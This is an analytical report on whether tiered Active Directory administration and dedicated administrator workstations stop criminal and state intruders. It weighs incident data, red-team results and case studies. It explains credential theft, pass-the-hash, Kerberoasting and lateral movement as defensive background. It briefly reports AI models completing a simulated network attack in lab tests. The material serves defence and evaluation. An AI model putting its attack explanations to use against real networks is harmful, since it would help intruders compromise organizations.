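# Do Tiered Administration and Dedicated Workstations Stop State Hackers? The Evidence

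## What tiered administration and dedicated workstations do

Tiered administration and dedicated workstations are security controls for the accounts with the most power over an organization's computers. Tiered administration sorts systems and accounts into levels and bars higher-level accounts from logging on to lower-level machines. A dedicated workstation, which Microsoft calls a privileged access workstation, is a locked-down computer that an administrator uses only for administration, with no email or general web browsing. Both controls are meant to keep an intruder who has already gotten in somewhere from taking over the whole network. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, considers it reasonable to assume that attackers could compromise at least one ordinary account and workstation on an organization's internet-connected network.

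Most large organizations manage their office computers through Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users, machines and permissions. The servers that run it, called domain controllers, check identities across the network. Whoever controls a domain controller therefore controls the network, including its mail and file servers and often its cloud services.

### How one laptop leads to the domain controller

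When a person logs on to a Windows computer, at the keyboard or through Remote Desktop, Windows keeps proof of the login in memory so that the user doesn't have to retype the password for every file share and printer. The proof can be a hash (a scrambled form of the password), a Kerberos ticket (a temporary pass from a domain controller) or, in some configurations, the password itself. An intruder with administrator rights on the machine can copy these secrets and use them to access other computers as that user. Doing this with a hash is called "pass-the-hash", and it works even if the intruder never learns the password.

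According to Microsoft's reference table of administrative tools, a Remote Desktop login leaves reusable secrets on the remote computer, while the standard form of PowerShell remoting, a command-line tool, does not. A scheduled task that runs under an administrator's account is worse than either, because Windows also saves the password on disk. Every tool exposes the secrets on the computer the administrator is working from.

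*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2*, a Microsoft white paper (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014), describes a network as a graph, as seen by an intruder collecting these secrets. Each computer holds the logins of certain accounts, and each account gives access to certain computers. The intruder searches for a path from a machine they already control to the domain controller.

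A hypothetical firm has an accountant, a help-desk technician, a server administrator and a domain administrator. The accountant opens a phishing email, and an intruder gains full control of the laptop. When the laptop malfunctions, the technician connects by Remote Desktop, using an account with administrator rights on every laptop in the firm. The intruder copies that login and moves from laptop to laptop until he finds one where the server administrator has logged on to install software. He copies that login too and uses it to get into the file servers. The domain administrator is repairing a backup on one of them, so the intruder copies the domain administrator's login and uses it to log on to the domain controller. The intruder didn't have to crack any encryption or discover an unknown software flaw, and every administrator was doing routine work.

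### The tier rule

Jungles and colleagues propose three tiers. Tier 0 holds the systems and accounts that can take control of all the others, tier 1 holds the servers and their administrators, and tier 2 holds the workstations and the help desk. Every account and machine belongs to exactly one tier, and a person with duties in two tiers gets two accounts with different passwords. An account may not control anything in a higher tier, and it may not log on to a machine in a lower tier, because that would leave its credentials there.

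Windows can enforce the logon part of the rule, so no one has to remember to follow it. Administrators set policies that deny high-tier accounts every kind of logon on lower-tier machines.

| Step in the climb | Effect of the tier rule |
|---|---|
| The intruder takes the accountant's laptop by phishing | None |
| The intruder copies the help-desk login and opens the other laptops | None, because the help desk and the laptops are both in tier 2 |
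| The intruder copies the server administrator's login from a laptop | Removed, because that account can no longer log on to laptops |
| The intruder copies the domain administrator's login from a file server | Removed, because that account can no longer log on to servers |

An intruder can still take over every laptop the firm owns. Windows' Restricted Admin mode makes help-desk work less risky by letting the technician connect to a laptop by Remote Desktop without sending it reusable credentials. But, as Jungles and colleagues acknowledge, a machine in this mode accepts a password hash in place of a password, so an intruder who already has an administrator's hash gains another way in.

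Much of the difficulty is deciding what belongs in tier zero. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, includes domain controllers, backup servers, the root server for digital certificates and the server that links the directory to Microsoft's cloud. Jungles and colleagues add anyone who runs the virtualization software under a domain controller, or a management system that can change the domain controller's settings. Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* gives the general rule, the "clean source principle", that anything that controls a system must be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. An old network may contain many thousands of these control relationships, some of them circular, and if defenders overlook even one,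 it can reopen an attacker's path to tier zero.

Microsoft has since extended the model to cloud services. *Design an enterprise access architecture* expands tier zero into a "control plane" that includes cloud identity systems and the central enforcement of access rules. The agencies judge that this newer model makes many attacks on Active Directory much harder and some impossible, and that it pushes intruders toward riskier techniques that defenders are more likely to notice. The agencies see a great many intrusions, but this is their opinion rather than a measurement.

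### Why the rule needs a separate computer

The server administrator in the invented firm no longer logs on to other people's laptops, but still works on a laptop. To reach a file server, the administrator opens Remote Desktop on the same laptop used for email and types the server password. The session runs on a tier 1 machine, so a policy that only denies logons to laptops may not block it. But the intruder with the help-desk login controls that laptop and can steal the password by recording keystrokes, even if neither the administrator's server account nor the server was compromised beforehand.

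Jungles and colleagues write that typing a password or smartcard PIN into a computer, or plugging in an authentication device, gives that computer the account's powers. A second login factor does not prevent this, because an intruder can wait until the administrator has logged in and then use the open session or steal the session token. The token is proof of a completed login, and it lets a thief act as the user without the password.

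With a dedicated workstation, administrators no longer manage systems from their everyday laptops. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* describes a configuration in which the workstation blocks every website outside an approved list, runs only approved programs and prevents its user from changing the setup. Administrators use another computer for email and ordinary browsing. This separation matters most, because email and the web are the most common routes for phishing.

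The workstation also has to be in the same tier as the accounts people use on it. If the help desk can administer a domain administrator's workstation, an attacker with a stolen help-desk login can take it over. The organization also has to make the workstation compulsory. It can do this with Windows authentication policies, under which a domain controller accepts an account only from named machines, so a password stolen elsewhere is of little use. Without such a policy, an administrator in a hurry can skip the workstation. Jungles and colleagues admit that separate machines are inconvenient, and warn that systems which are hard to use give administrators a reason to find easier ways around them.

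Some organizations save on hardware by running their everyday and administrative systems on one computer, with one of them inside a virtual machine. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* allows the everyday system to run inside the dedicated workstation but not the reverse, because an attacker who compromises an everyday computer can also compromise an administrative system running inside it.

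### How a jump host differs

A jump host, or bastion host, is a shared server that administrators log on to first to reach sensitive systems. It gives the organization one place to record sessions and require approvals. It is easily confused with a dedicated workstation because both can be locked down, but a jump host does not secure the computer an administrator connects from. An administrator who connects from an ordinary laptop still types the password on that laptop, and an intruder there can steal the login or act through the open session.

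Microsoft's *Privileged access* rejects some vendors' claim that access-management products, which store administrators' passwords and broker their sessions, make up for an infected device. It cites the company's own incident investigations. Microsoft sells competing services, so its word alone is not enough evidence, but how these products work also supports its conclusion, because whoever controls the administrator's keyboard and screen controls what passes through the jump host.

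A jump host also gathers the most valuable logins in one place. *When the shield becomes the sword* (UgurTGudekli, 2026), a post from Microsoft's incident response team, describes an intruder who went from a help-desk workstation to control of the whole domain in under four hours through the organization's access-management server. The team often finds one such server in tier 1 that both server administrators and domain administrators use. An intruder who steals a server administrator's login then controls the server and only has to wait for a domain administrator to connect. Sometimes the intruder doesn't need to wait, because the server's own service account can reset domain administrators' passwords.

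Vendors reply that they harden these servers, and UgurTGudekli agrees that this has value. Some products, for instance, never pass the domain administrator's own secrets to the target. But someone who administers the server's tier can turn off many of the protections with ordinary Windows tools. The remedy is a separate host for each tier, with the tier zero host reachable only from tier zero workstations. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise recommends using hardened workstations and jump hosts together.

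### Criminals and state operators

These controls work the same way whoever the intruder is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe criminals taking control of Active Directory for money and states doing so for espionage. The two groups differ in how they choose victims and how they respond to the first obstacle. In a commodity attack, criminals use widely available tools against whichever victims are easiest. A state operator, meaning a hacking team working for a government or under its direction, may use the same tools, but it often has an assigned target and so has less reason to give up and look for an easier target.

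RAND (2024), an American research organization, sorted attackers by capacity in a study of how to protect the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions, and three of the five classes matter here:

- **OC3** covers operations comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, and also insiders, who have less skill and money but much more access.
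- **OC4** covers operations comparable to 100 people working for a year with up to $10 million and the resources of a state behind them, which the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 times a year.
- **OC5** covers the handful of operations that the most capable states care about most, comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion.

RAND matches each class of attacker with a security level meant to withstand it. Most state operators belong in OC4, and the best criminal groups in OC3.

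The usual argument for both controls is that they raise the attacker's costs, and Microsoft frames its whole strategy for privileged access this way. The argument's strength depends on the class of attacker. It is strong against a criminal with a choice of victims. It is weaker against a state because, as RAND points out, a well-funded state team has already paid for its tools and reuses them many times, so one more operation costs far less than building them did. The argument that the controls help detection probably applies better to states. When the tiers block the easy path, an intruder has to act in more unusual ways, which are easier to notice, and a state that wants to stay hidden for years has more to lose from an alarm than a thief who needs only a weekend.

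### What the controls leave open

Neither control protects data that ordinary users can read. An intruder on an accountant's laptop can open the accountant's mail and shared folders without stealing an administrator's login, and that may be all a spy wants. Jungles and colleagues suggest extending the same kind of isolation to departments with sensitive data, but an organization can complete its tiering without this addition.

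The tier rule restricts where an administrator's login may be used, but it depends on the domain controller or cloud login service being able to tell a real login from a forged one. An attacker who can forge an administrator's login does not need to work up from a lower tier. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes a category for undermining the access control system itself, through faults in its code, deliberate backdoors, or theft of the secret material on which a login protocol relies.

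Active Directory also has design weaknesses that fall somewhere in between. In an attack known as Kerberoasting, an attacker with any user account asks a domain controller for a ticket to a service. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key made from the service account's password, which lets the attacker guess the password offline. If the service account belongs to the domain administrators' group, one weak password can give an attacker control of the domain. A thorough tiering project would remove that account from the group, but one that dealt only with human administrators would miss it.

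Neither control stops a domain administrator who turns against the organization, because that person works at an approved workstation with an approved account. Tiering does limit the damage that a disloyal server administrator can do. For administrators in the top tier, Microsoft recommends requiring a second person in critical procedures, so that a disloyal one would need an accomplice.

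## How to judge whether a case tests the controls

A case is evidence about tiered administration and dedicated workstations only if the intruder encountered them. An organization can have both and suffer a breach unrelated to either, or escape harm without them because the intruder lost interest. Even when the intruder did encounter the controls, whether they worked depends on what "stopping" an intruder means.

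### Four meanings of "stop"

The plainest meaning of "stop" is that the intruder never reaches tier zero. Investigators check this by looking for the intruder's logins on domain controllers and the systems that manage them. The check is only as reliable as the logs, and an intruder who never reached tier zero may still have taken data that ordinary users can read.

The controls can also slow the intruder down, which helps the defenders if they use the extra time. The relevant measure is the time from the first foothold to control of tier zero, which was under four hours in the access-management case that UgurTGudekli described. Most published figures instead measure dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before anyone detects them, and a longer dwell time is worse for the defenders. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the annual report of Google's incident response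 firm, median dwell time in 2025 was 14 days across all its investigations and 122 days for espionage. Dwell time depends on how well the intruder hides and how hard the defenders look. In 14% of cases the victims learned of the breach from the attackers themselves, typically through a ransom note.

The controls may also force an intruder to do things that defenders can see. If domain administrators log on only from a few known machines, a domain administrator's login from an accountant's laptop is suspicious, whereas on a network without tiers it is routine. CISA (2024), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, argues that restricting the administration of critical systems to designated accounts and machines sharply reduces the routine activity in which an intruder can hide. A case counts as an example of this outcome only if there is evidence that the restriction produced an alert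 and that someone acted on it.

Finally, an intruder who gets in may reach fewer machines or mailboxes, or keep access for less time. This outcome is the hardest to measure, because nobody can observe what the same intruder would have taken without the controls. The closest substitute is a victim without the controls in the same campaign. For espionage, this is also the most important outcome, because the intruder is after the data and tier zero is only a way to get it.

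NIST, the US standards agency, divides the problem similarly in its guidance on cyber resilience, which aims to impede intruders' movement, increase their work and reduce their time on target. In a single case, the controls can succeed on one measure and fail on another. For example, the tier rule might delay an intruder by a month but fail to limit the loss, because the intruder then copies everything.

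### The case grades

Six grades describe the state of the controls in a case and what happened to them. The examples use the invented firm with the accountant and the domain administrator.

| Grade | Question that assigns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Did the organization have neither control? | The domain administrator logs on to a file server, and the intruder copies the login there |
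| Partial | Did the intruder use a gap that full deployment would have closed? | The firm left its backup server in tier 1, and the intruder uses it to take over a domain controller |
| Bypassed | Did the intruder take a route that the controls don't cover even when complete? | The intruder forges an administrator's login |
| Broken | Did the intruder defeat a control directly? | The intruder takes over the domain administrator's dedicated workstation through an unknown software flaw |
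| Held | Did the intruder run into the controls and fail to get past them? | A domain controller refuses a stolen password because it comes from an unapproved machine |
| Unknown | Is there too little information to answer these questions? | The firm announces only that someone gained unauthorized access |

Only broken and held cases test the controls directly. An absent case shows how intruders work without the controls, and an analyst can identify the steps that tiering would have removed. But an analyst can only predict that tiering would have stopped the intruder, since a state operator who finds one path closed may look for another. A bypassed case shows where the protection ends. The best-known example is Storm-0558, a Chinese group that forged login tokens to read email in Microsoft's cloud.

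We need a fixed standard to tell a partial deployment from bypassed controls. Otherwise, anyone who favors the controls can excuse every failure by calling the deployment incomplete. A workable rule is to call the deployment partial if guidance published before the intrusion told organizations to close the route the attackers used, and to call the controls bypassed if it didn't. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list backup servers in tier 0, so a firm that left one in tier 1 had a partial deployment. CISA's SILENTSHIELD test of a federal agency is also a partial case, because server and domain administrators there sometimes shared a jump host.

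Partial cases provide little evidence about the design of the controls, but some evidence about what a buyer is likely to end up with. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies that link security measures to real incidents, concludes that how an organization implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. In a study of Microsoft accounts, a second login factor cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organizations, the same measure was associated with the smallest reduction in insurance claims. The review suggests that Marsh's clients may have rolled it out inconsistently or faced more capable attackers. If competent organizations regularly leave gaps in their tiers, the next organization to try will probably leave gaps too.

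A grade of "held" requires evidence that the intruder tried to get past the control. An intruder who finds the wanted files on a shared drive and leaves has not tested the controls. The grade should also be listed with the attacker's class, because a control that works against one class may fail against another. In a study of Google accounts that the review cites, device-based login checks prevented 94% of phishing-based attacks but only 76% of targeted attacks. A tier rule that held against a commodity attack therefore might not hold against an OC4 team.

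Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual study of data breaches, offers a good model for handling cases with too little detail. Verizon treats "unknown" as "unmeasured" and leaves those records out of its sample sizes. If a report doesn't say whether the controls were in place, marking them absent because most networks lack tiers would count an assumption as evidence.

### Where the accounts come from

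Mandiant, an incident response firm, takes its figures from its own investigations. If tiering confines an intruder to one laptop, the victim can wipe the laptop and may never call an outside firm. Verizon draws on more sources, with records from law enforcement, insurers, law firms and forensic firms, but its data is similarly filtered. It includes an attack only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, and a contributor had a sufficiently detailed record. Verizon also acknowledges that classified breaches are less likely to reach it, which is a particular problem for studying state operators.

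Many of the firms that publish incident data also sell defenses. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* warns that this leads to publication bias, because vendors are unlikely to release a study showing that their product doesn't work.

**Red teams.** Testers know exactly what they did, so their accounts can answer questions that investigators of real intrusions have to leave open. But testers work under deadlines and rules. CISA's team announced itself to the agency's defenders after five months and left its traces in the logs for them to study. A state operator can keep trying for years, delete the logs and bribe an employee. If a red team gets through, a capable state team probably could too, but a red team's failure shows only that the controls held against that team, for that long and under those rules.

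Private companies can also withhold their security test results. *Lessons Lost*, a study by Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), quotes a lawyer who told testers to leave their report in draft after one terrible test.

**Victims.** Laws in many places require organizations to disclose certain breaches, but a company that stops an intruder at the first laptop usually has no such duty and little to gain from announcing it. Even after a breach, the technical details often stay private. Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, mostly about practice in the United States. Most of the lawyers who direct breach investigations discouraged formal written reports, because people suing the victim could obtain them. One investigator said that lawyers request a formal report in less than 5% of cases. Another described a long argument over whether a report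 could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

To grade a case, a reader needs to know which accounts the tier rule covered and where the administrators logged on, but a cautious lawyer removes facts like these. A victim also has more reason to conceal a missing control than one that worked, so the controls were probably absent or partial more often in the unknown cases than in the known ones.

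**Intrusions that nobody found.** In 34% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim learned of the compromise from an outsider such as the police or a security company. When an intrusion is found late, the evidence may be gone. Mandiant's summary of its *M-Trends 2026* report (Kutscher, 2026) describes intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM and stayed for nearly 400 days. A victim that keeps its logs for only 90 days can't tell how such an intruder got in, so the method of entry is recorded as unknown.

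Some operations never become public. RAND included a few advanced state methods in its list of ways to steal model weights because several experts testified that attackers had used them, although there was no public evidence. Outsiders can't check that testimony, but it is a reason not to treat the public cases as the limit of what states can do. It also weakens every "held" grade, because an organization that believes its controls held may not have found the intruder who broke them.

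### Why the public record looks like failure

An invented example shows how much selective publication can distort the record. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts on organizations with an effective control and 100 on organizations with a weak one. Attackers succeed 20 times against the effective control and 60 times against the weak one. Victims publish half of the breaches and 5% of the stopped attempts.

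| | Effective control | Weak control |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 20 | 60 |
| Stopped attempts | 80 | 40 |
| Published breaches | 10 | 30 |
| Published stopped attempts | 4 | 2 |
| Breaches as a share of published cases | 71% | 94% |

The effective control stops four out of five attempts, but 10 of its 14 public cases are breaches. Someone who read only the public cases would conclude that both the effective control and the weak one usually fail.

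In this example, a breach is ten times as likely to become public as a stopped attempt, so the public ratio of breaches to stopped attempts is ten times the true ratio. For the effective control, the true ratio is 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the public ratio is 10 to 4, or 2.5. Dividing the public ratio by ten recovers the true one, but nobody knows the multiplier for real intrusions. A control that stops 40 attempts in 100 can have the same public share of breaches as one that stops 80. If organizations with the weak control published 30% of their stopped attempts, the public record would contain 30 breaches and 12 stopped attempts, and breaches would make up 71% of it, as they do for the effective control.

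Undiscovered intrusions distort the record in the opposite direction, because it leaves out the failures nobody detected. Nobody knows how many there are either, so we can't calculate a figure that corrects for both errors.

Counting public cases is therefore a poor way to measure how often the controls work. A single well-documented case is more useful because it can show that a particular route exists, or that a restriction blocked a particular step, no matter how many other cases stayed secret.

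### Credit and blame when several defenses are present

Organizations that build tiers often use other strong defenses too. They may give administrators physical security keys, separate the server network from the office network, and employ analysts to watch for intruders. Suppose an intruder at such a firm takes over the accountant's laptop and steals an administrator's password, but the firm expels the intruder two days later with tier zero intact. The password may have been useless without the security key, or the laptop may have had no network connection to the servers. The tier rule may have kept the domain administrator's login out of reach, or an analyst may have spotted the intruder quickly. If the firm says only that its "layered defenses" worked, outsiders can't tell which of these mattered.

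A detailed account of an intrusion makes it possible to judge the controls step by step. If the logs show that a domain controller refused a stolen password because it came from an unapproved machine, the restriction on machines blocked that step. Another defense might have blocked it anyway. If the intruder also lacked the required security key, either defense was enough, and removing one would have changed nothing. In other cases two defenses work only together, as when a tier rule delays an intruder for the two days an analyst needs to notice the intrusion.

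Blaming a control for a breach requires the same care. If an intruder compromises a dedicated workstation and uses it unnoticed for six months, the workstation failed to keep the intruder out and the monitoring failed to limit the damage. If the intruder steals files that any employee could open, the breach is not evidence that the tier rule was weak.

Statistics across many organizations don't easily separate these effects. One study in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* found that 69% of ransomware victims with a second login factor paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without. A second login factor doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the likelier explanation is that well-run organizations have both the login factor and the ability to recover. Comparisons can also make good controls look ineffective. Financial firms invest in the best controls and still suffer many incidents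 because more attackers target them. *SoK*, Woods and Böhme's paper on measuring cyber risk, likewise shows how simple statistical relationships produce spurious results about security.

A randomized trial of tiering would solve much of this problem, but none of the 18 studies in the review was one. Researchers also tend to study what they can scan from the internet, such as open ports and outdated software. These scans can't detect tiers or dedicated workstations, which are internal, so the shortage of statistics about them is not evidence that they don't work.

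## Incident figures for ordinary criminal attacks

Tiered administration and dedicated workstations should work best against criminals, who can move on to another victim when a network is hard to break into. Most public incident data also comes from criminal attacks. If the controls have a measurable effect, it should appear in the records of ransomware attacks, in which intruders encrypt an organization's files, often after copying them, and demand payment.

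### Microsoft's 2022 findings

The *Digital Defense Report 2022* summarizes about a year of Microsoft's responses to ransomware attacks (Microsoft, 2022). None of the affected organizations had properly separated their administrators' credentials by using dedicated workstations to manage identity systems and other valuable assets. Eighty-eight percent did not follow best practice for Active Directory and its cloud counterpart.

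Microsoft does not state how many organizations these findings cover. Its experts investigated more than 100 ransomware incidents in depth that year, but those appear to be a separate set of cases. The percentages suggest that the findings cover only 25 organizations. Ten detailed findings about the victims, and the shares of the eight industries they came from, are all multiples of 4%, as they would be with 25 organizations. With 50, about half of these figures should have fallen between those multiples, on values such as 70% or 86%. The estimate isn't certain, because a summary chart beside the findings includes figures that don't fit it, such as the 93% of investigations that revealed weak controls on privileged access and on movement between machines. Those figures probably come from a different count.

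### What "none had it" proves

If no victim had a particular control, the control may work, or it may be useless and rarely used. If a share *p* of all organizations has a control that does nothing, each victim lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* victims lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of organizations with a useless control | 20 victims | 25 victims | 40 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
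| 1% | 82% | 78% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% | 28% | 13% |
| 10% | 12% | 7% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.01% |

If 5% of organizations used dedicated workstations and the workstations gave no protection, a sample of 25 victims would still produce Microsoft's finding 28% of the time. That chance falls below 5%, the usual threshold in statistics, only if adoption exceeds about 11%. The finding is therefore strong evidence only if dedicated workstations were common in 2022, and Microsoft presents it without an adoption rate. The relevant rate is also lower than the share of organizations that had bought the machines, because Microsoft looked for proper separation and probably would not have counted a firm whose administrators often skipped their workstations.

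Even if the adoption rate were known, Microsoft's finding would be weak evidence of how well the control works. If 10% of organizations have the control and it halves their risk, about 5% of victims will have it, and there is a 26% chance that none of 25 victims will. That chance is 7% if the control is useless and 100% if it is perfect. The finding is therefore about 14 times as likely with a perfect control as with a useless one, but only about 4 times as likely as with a half-effective one. At 1% adoption, it would be just 1.3 times as likely with a perfect control as with a useless one.

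The finding lacks a comparison group. In Microsoft's own model of ransomware, 60 out of 2,500 potential targets encounter activity linked to known ransomware attackers. The attackers get into 20 of those, and one suffers a successful ransomware attack. The other 19 could serve as the comparison group. If dedicated workstations were much more common among those 19 than among the victims, that would be far better evidence than the absence of such workstations among victims alone.

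### The victims' other weaknesses

Even that comparison would have to account for the other strong defenses that organizations with dedicated workstations tend to have, and these effects are hard to separate in Microsoft's figures. Of the victims, 88% did not require a second login factor for their most powerful accounts, and 84% did not use controls such as just-in-time access, which grants administrator rights only for as long as a task needs them. Another 68% had no effective process for installing security updates, and 60% had no software for detecting intrusions on individual computers. No victim had dedicated workstations but lacked the other defenses. If there were 25 victims, only three required a second factor for their most powerful accounts, which is too few to estimate what happens to organizations that have that protection but no dedicated workstations.

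A study that separated the effects would compare organizations with similar updates, detection and login security but different administrator practices. Insurers are well placed to do this because they can ask clients about their defenses and later see which clients file claims. They would have to ask both whether a client has dedicated workstations and whether its administrators can bypass them.

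Microsoft's larger set of more than 100 incidents is better evidence because it covers what the attackers did. In 75% of them, the attackers used a stolen account with elevated rights to spread malware across the network. Microsoft concludes that infecting an entire organization depends on access to a highly privileged account, such as a domain administrator's. This supports the controls whatever the adoption rate, because criminals relied on the kind of login that tiering is meant to protect. It is unclear how many would have found another way if they couldn't get such a login.

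### How criminals gain privileges now

The ways attackers enter networks have changed since 2022. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of the 2025 investigations where the firm could identify an entry point. Voice phishing, in which the attacker telephones an employee, came second at 11%, while email phishing fell to 6% from 14% a year earlier. Microsoft (2025) sorts its cases differently and attributes 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering of any kind, 18% to unpatched web systems and 12% to exposed remote services.

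Both controls matter only after the break-in, when the intruder looks for a more powerful login. Email phishing has declined, but a workstation without email can still help because criminals have other ways to reach administrators' computers. Kutscher, of Mandiant, describes a ransomware group that spreads a backdoor through fake installers, usually for IT administration tools. In another case, a user followed a malicious advertisement and downloaded a doctored copy of a popular program for logging on to remote servers. Administrators are the most likely to want such programs. A dedicated workstation that blocks unapproved websites and software would stop both tricks, unless someone approved the fake program.

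The group known as Scattered Spider uses voice phishing. Its members phone help desks, pose as employees and ask for a password reset or a change to the second login factor. Under complete tiering, help-desk staff can't change the accounts of server or domain administrators, so even a convincing caller can't get those accounts from them. The caller can still get an ordinary employee's account and read everything that employee can.

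Criminals also move quickly. In 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, one group broke in and another carried on the attack. The median time before the second group had access was 22 seconds, compared with more than eight hours in 2022. Many of the groups that break in now install their partner's software automatically instead of advertising the access for sale. The partner may not use it until later, so the 22-second figure doesn't measure how soon someone began working inside the network.

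One of Kutscher's cases better illustrates how much time defenders have. An employee's browser downloaded malware from a compromised website, and about 70 minutes later the malware installed a tool belonging to UNC2165, Mandiant's name for a group that overlaps with the sanctioned Russian gang Evil Corp. After another 45 minutes, the group began exploring the network. It then stole logins and terabytes of data, destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. In another case, defenders removed an intruder within two hours, after spotting an attempt to collect credentials and information about the domain. They were unusually alert because a different group had just attacked the same organization with ransomware.

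In Mandiant's ransomware cases, intruders went undetected for a median of nine days, and in 48% of cases the victim learned of the intrusion within a week. Many found out from the ransom demand, so a short detection time often means only that the criminals finished sooner.

Automation may shorten the attacks further. In a digest of its latest *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft (2026) describes a criminal group that went from exploiting a web-facing flaw to deploying ransomware in as little as 24 hours. The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion followed in July 2026. In laboratory tests, two AI models completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help, although the network had no defenders. Microsoft still sees few attacks run by AI, and its red team expects AI to make existing attack paths easier to find and exploit, without creating a new class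 of attack. If so, complete tiering keeps its value, because a faster intruder still can't use a path that has been removed. Any path the defenders overlooked becomes more dangerous, since criminals can search for it with little effort.

On the overview page for the same report, Microsoft (2026) lists tiered administration and strict enforcement of privileged access among the best safeguards against cyberattacks, because attackers consistently exploit unnecessary privileges. This is a recommendation and does not measure how well either safeguard works.

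### A criminal intrusion, step by step

*The 120-Hour Threat* (2026), a case study by Airbus's security business, Airbus Protect, reconstructs an intrusion that began on July 12, 2025. Airbus Protect attributes it to the ransomware group Devman 2.0 and rates the operator's technical skill as low to medium. The victim's VPN appliance, which employees use to connect from outside, was missing security updates, and the intruder probably exploited a flaw in it to obtain a working administrator login.

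The table sets the main steps beside the probable effect of complete tiering. It assumes that the first login belonged to a server administrator.

| Time after first login | What the intruder did | Effect of complete tiering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Logged on to an application server through the VPN | None |
| Within the first hour | Moved to the file server by Remote Desktop | None, because both servers are in tier 1 |
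| 1 hour | Copied logins from memory and gained domain administrator rights | **Path cut, because no domain administrator could have logged on there** |
| 3 hours | Moved to the domain controller | Prevented, unless the intruder found another route |
| 7 to 10 hours | Copied gigabytes of data to a cloud storage account | Little, for files on the file server |
| Day 3 | Added a disguised account to the domain administrators' group | Prevented, unless the intruder found another route |

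The decisive step came an hour into the attack, when the intruder stole the logins of highly privileged accounts with Mimikatz, a widely available tool that copies logins from a Windows computer's memory. The invented firm lost its domain administrator's login in the same way.

Airbus Protect doesn't say what level of administrator login the intruder used first. If it already belonged to a domain administrator, complete tiering would have blocked the attack even earlier, because an application server would have refused that account. Either way, a domain administrator's login was usable or stored somewhere it shouldn't have been. Airbus Protect doesn't describe the victim's tiers, so tiering could have been either absent or partial.

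The intruder had at least one other possible route, a spreadsheet of unencrypted passwords found in a shared folder. If it contained a domain administrator's password, denying that account access to lower-tier machines would not have been enough to stop the intruder from using it. The victim would also have needed to restrict the account to approved workstations.

Tiering would probably not have prevented the theft of data either. A server administrator's login gives access to the file server, and the data there may be enough for an extortionist who threatens to publish it. But the intruder would have had more trouble reaching the rest of the network, and much more trouble encrypting all of it.

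Other defenses stopped the ransomware. The victim had already fixed the flaw in its backup software that the intruder tried to exploit on the first day. On the fourth day, the intruder returned to the application server to copy more files, and detection software there raised an alert. The response team isolated the affected machines before the intruder could encrypt anything.

### How few of the cases are espionage

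Microsoft found that more than half of the attacks with a known motive in its 2025 report were for money, while only 4% were purely espionage. It also found that a third of the attacks involved extortion, and 19% involved ransomware or destruction.

Mandiant's share looks much higher. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8% in 2024, and financially motivated groups made up 41%. But these are shares of groups rather than intrusions, and one group may be responsible for many intrusions. Mandiant's total also includes the 37% of groups whose goals are unknown, whereas Microsoft leaves out unknown motives. Without those groups, espionage groups would make up about a quarter of Mandiant's total. Neither firm's figure measures how often states attack organizations in general, because each depends on who hires the firm and which intrusions are discovered.

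An attacker's motive also does not always show who the attacker works for. Six of the groups that Mandiant classifies as financially motivated raise money for the North Korean government. They are state operators under this report's definition, but sorting groups by motive places them with ordinary ransomware gangs.

A large fall in overall incidents therefore doesn't show whether the controls stop spies. If they had stopped every attack with a known motive in Microsoft's 2025 data except pure espionage, the total would have fallen by 96%.

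## State intrusions where the controls were missing

Most incident figures cover criminal attacks, so evidence about state operators has to come from individual cases. Several of the best-documented victims had left administrators' logins in places that tiered administration forbids. These cases can show that state operators use the routes that the controls would close, but not that closing a route would have ended the operation. Some do contain clues about what the intruders would have tried next.

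### Testimony from an attacker

State hackers seldom explain their methods in public, but Rob Joyce did in January 2016, while he was running Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016), a talk at a security conference in San Francisco, he told defenders how to hinder hackers like those on his staff.

State hackers value the logins of network administrators more than those of executives, Zetter (2016) reported in the WIRED article *NSA Hacker Chief Explains How to Keep Him Out of Your System*. Once inside a network, they also look for passwords that programmers have written into software and passwords that old protocols send unencrypted. According to TechBeacon, a trade publication, Joyce's NSA unit tries to obtain domain administrator rights and moves between machines by pass-the-hash, a technique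 that was already more than 15 years old. A hacking unit of one of the most capable states was therefore moving between machines and gaining higher rights in the same way as ordinary criminals.

Joyce also played down the importance of unknown software flaws. On any large network, he said, "persistence and focus will get you in" without them. If a security test finds that 97 things pass and three obscure ones fail, a state team will use the three. It will also wait for a temporary opening, such as a weekend when a supplier asks for remote access to repair a device. An overlooked path to tier zero in a partly finished tiering project is the kind of small weakness that Joyce's staff searched for. He claimed that they took the time to know a network better than the people who designed it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who defend against such intrusions, agree that intruders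 sometimes understand an organization's Active Directory better than the organization does.

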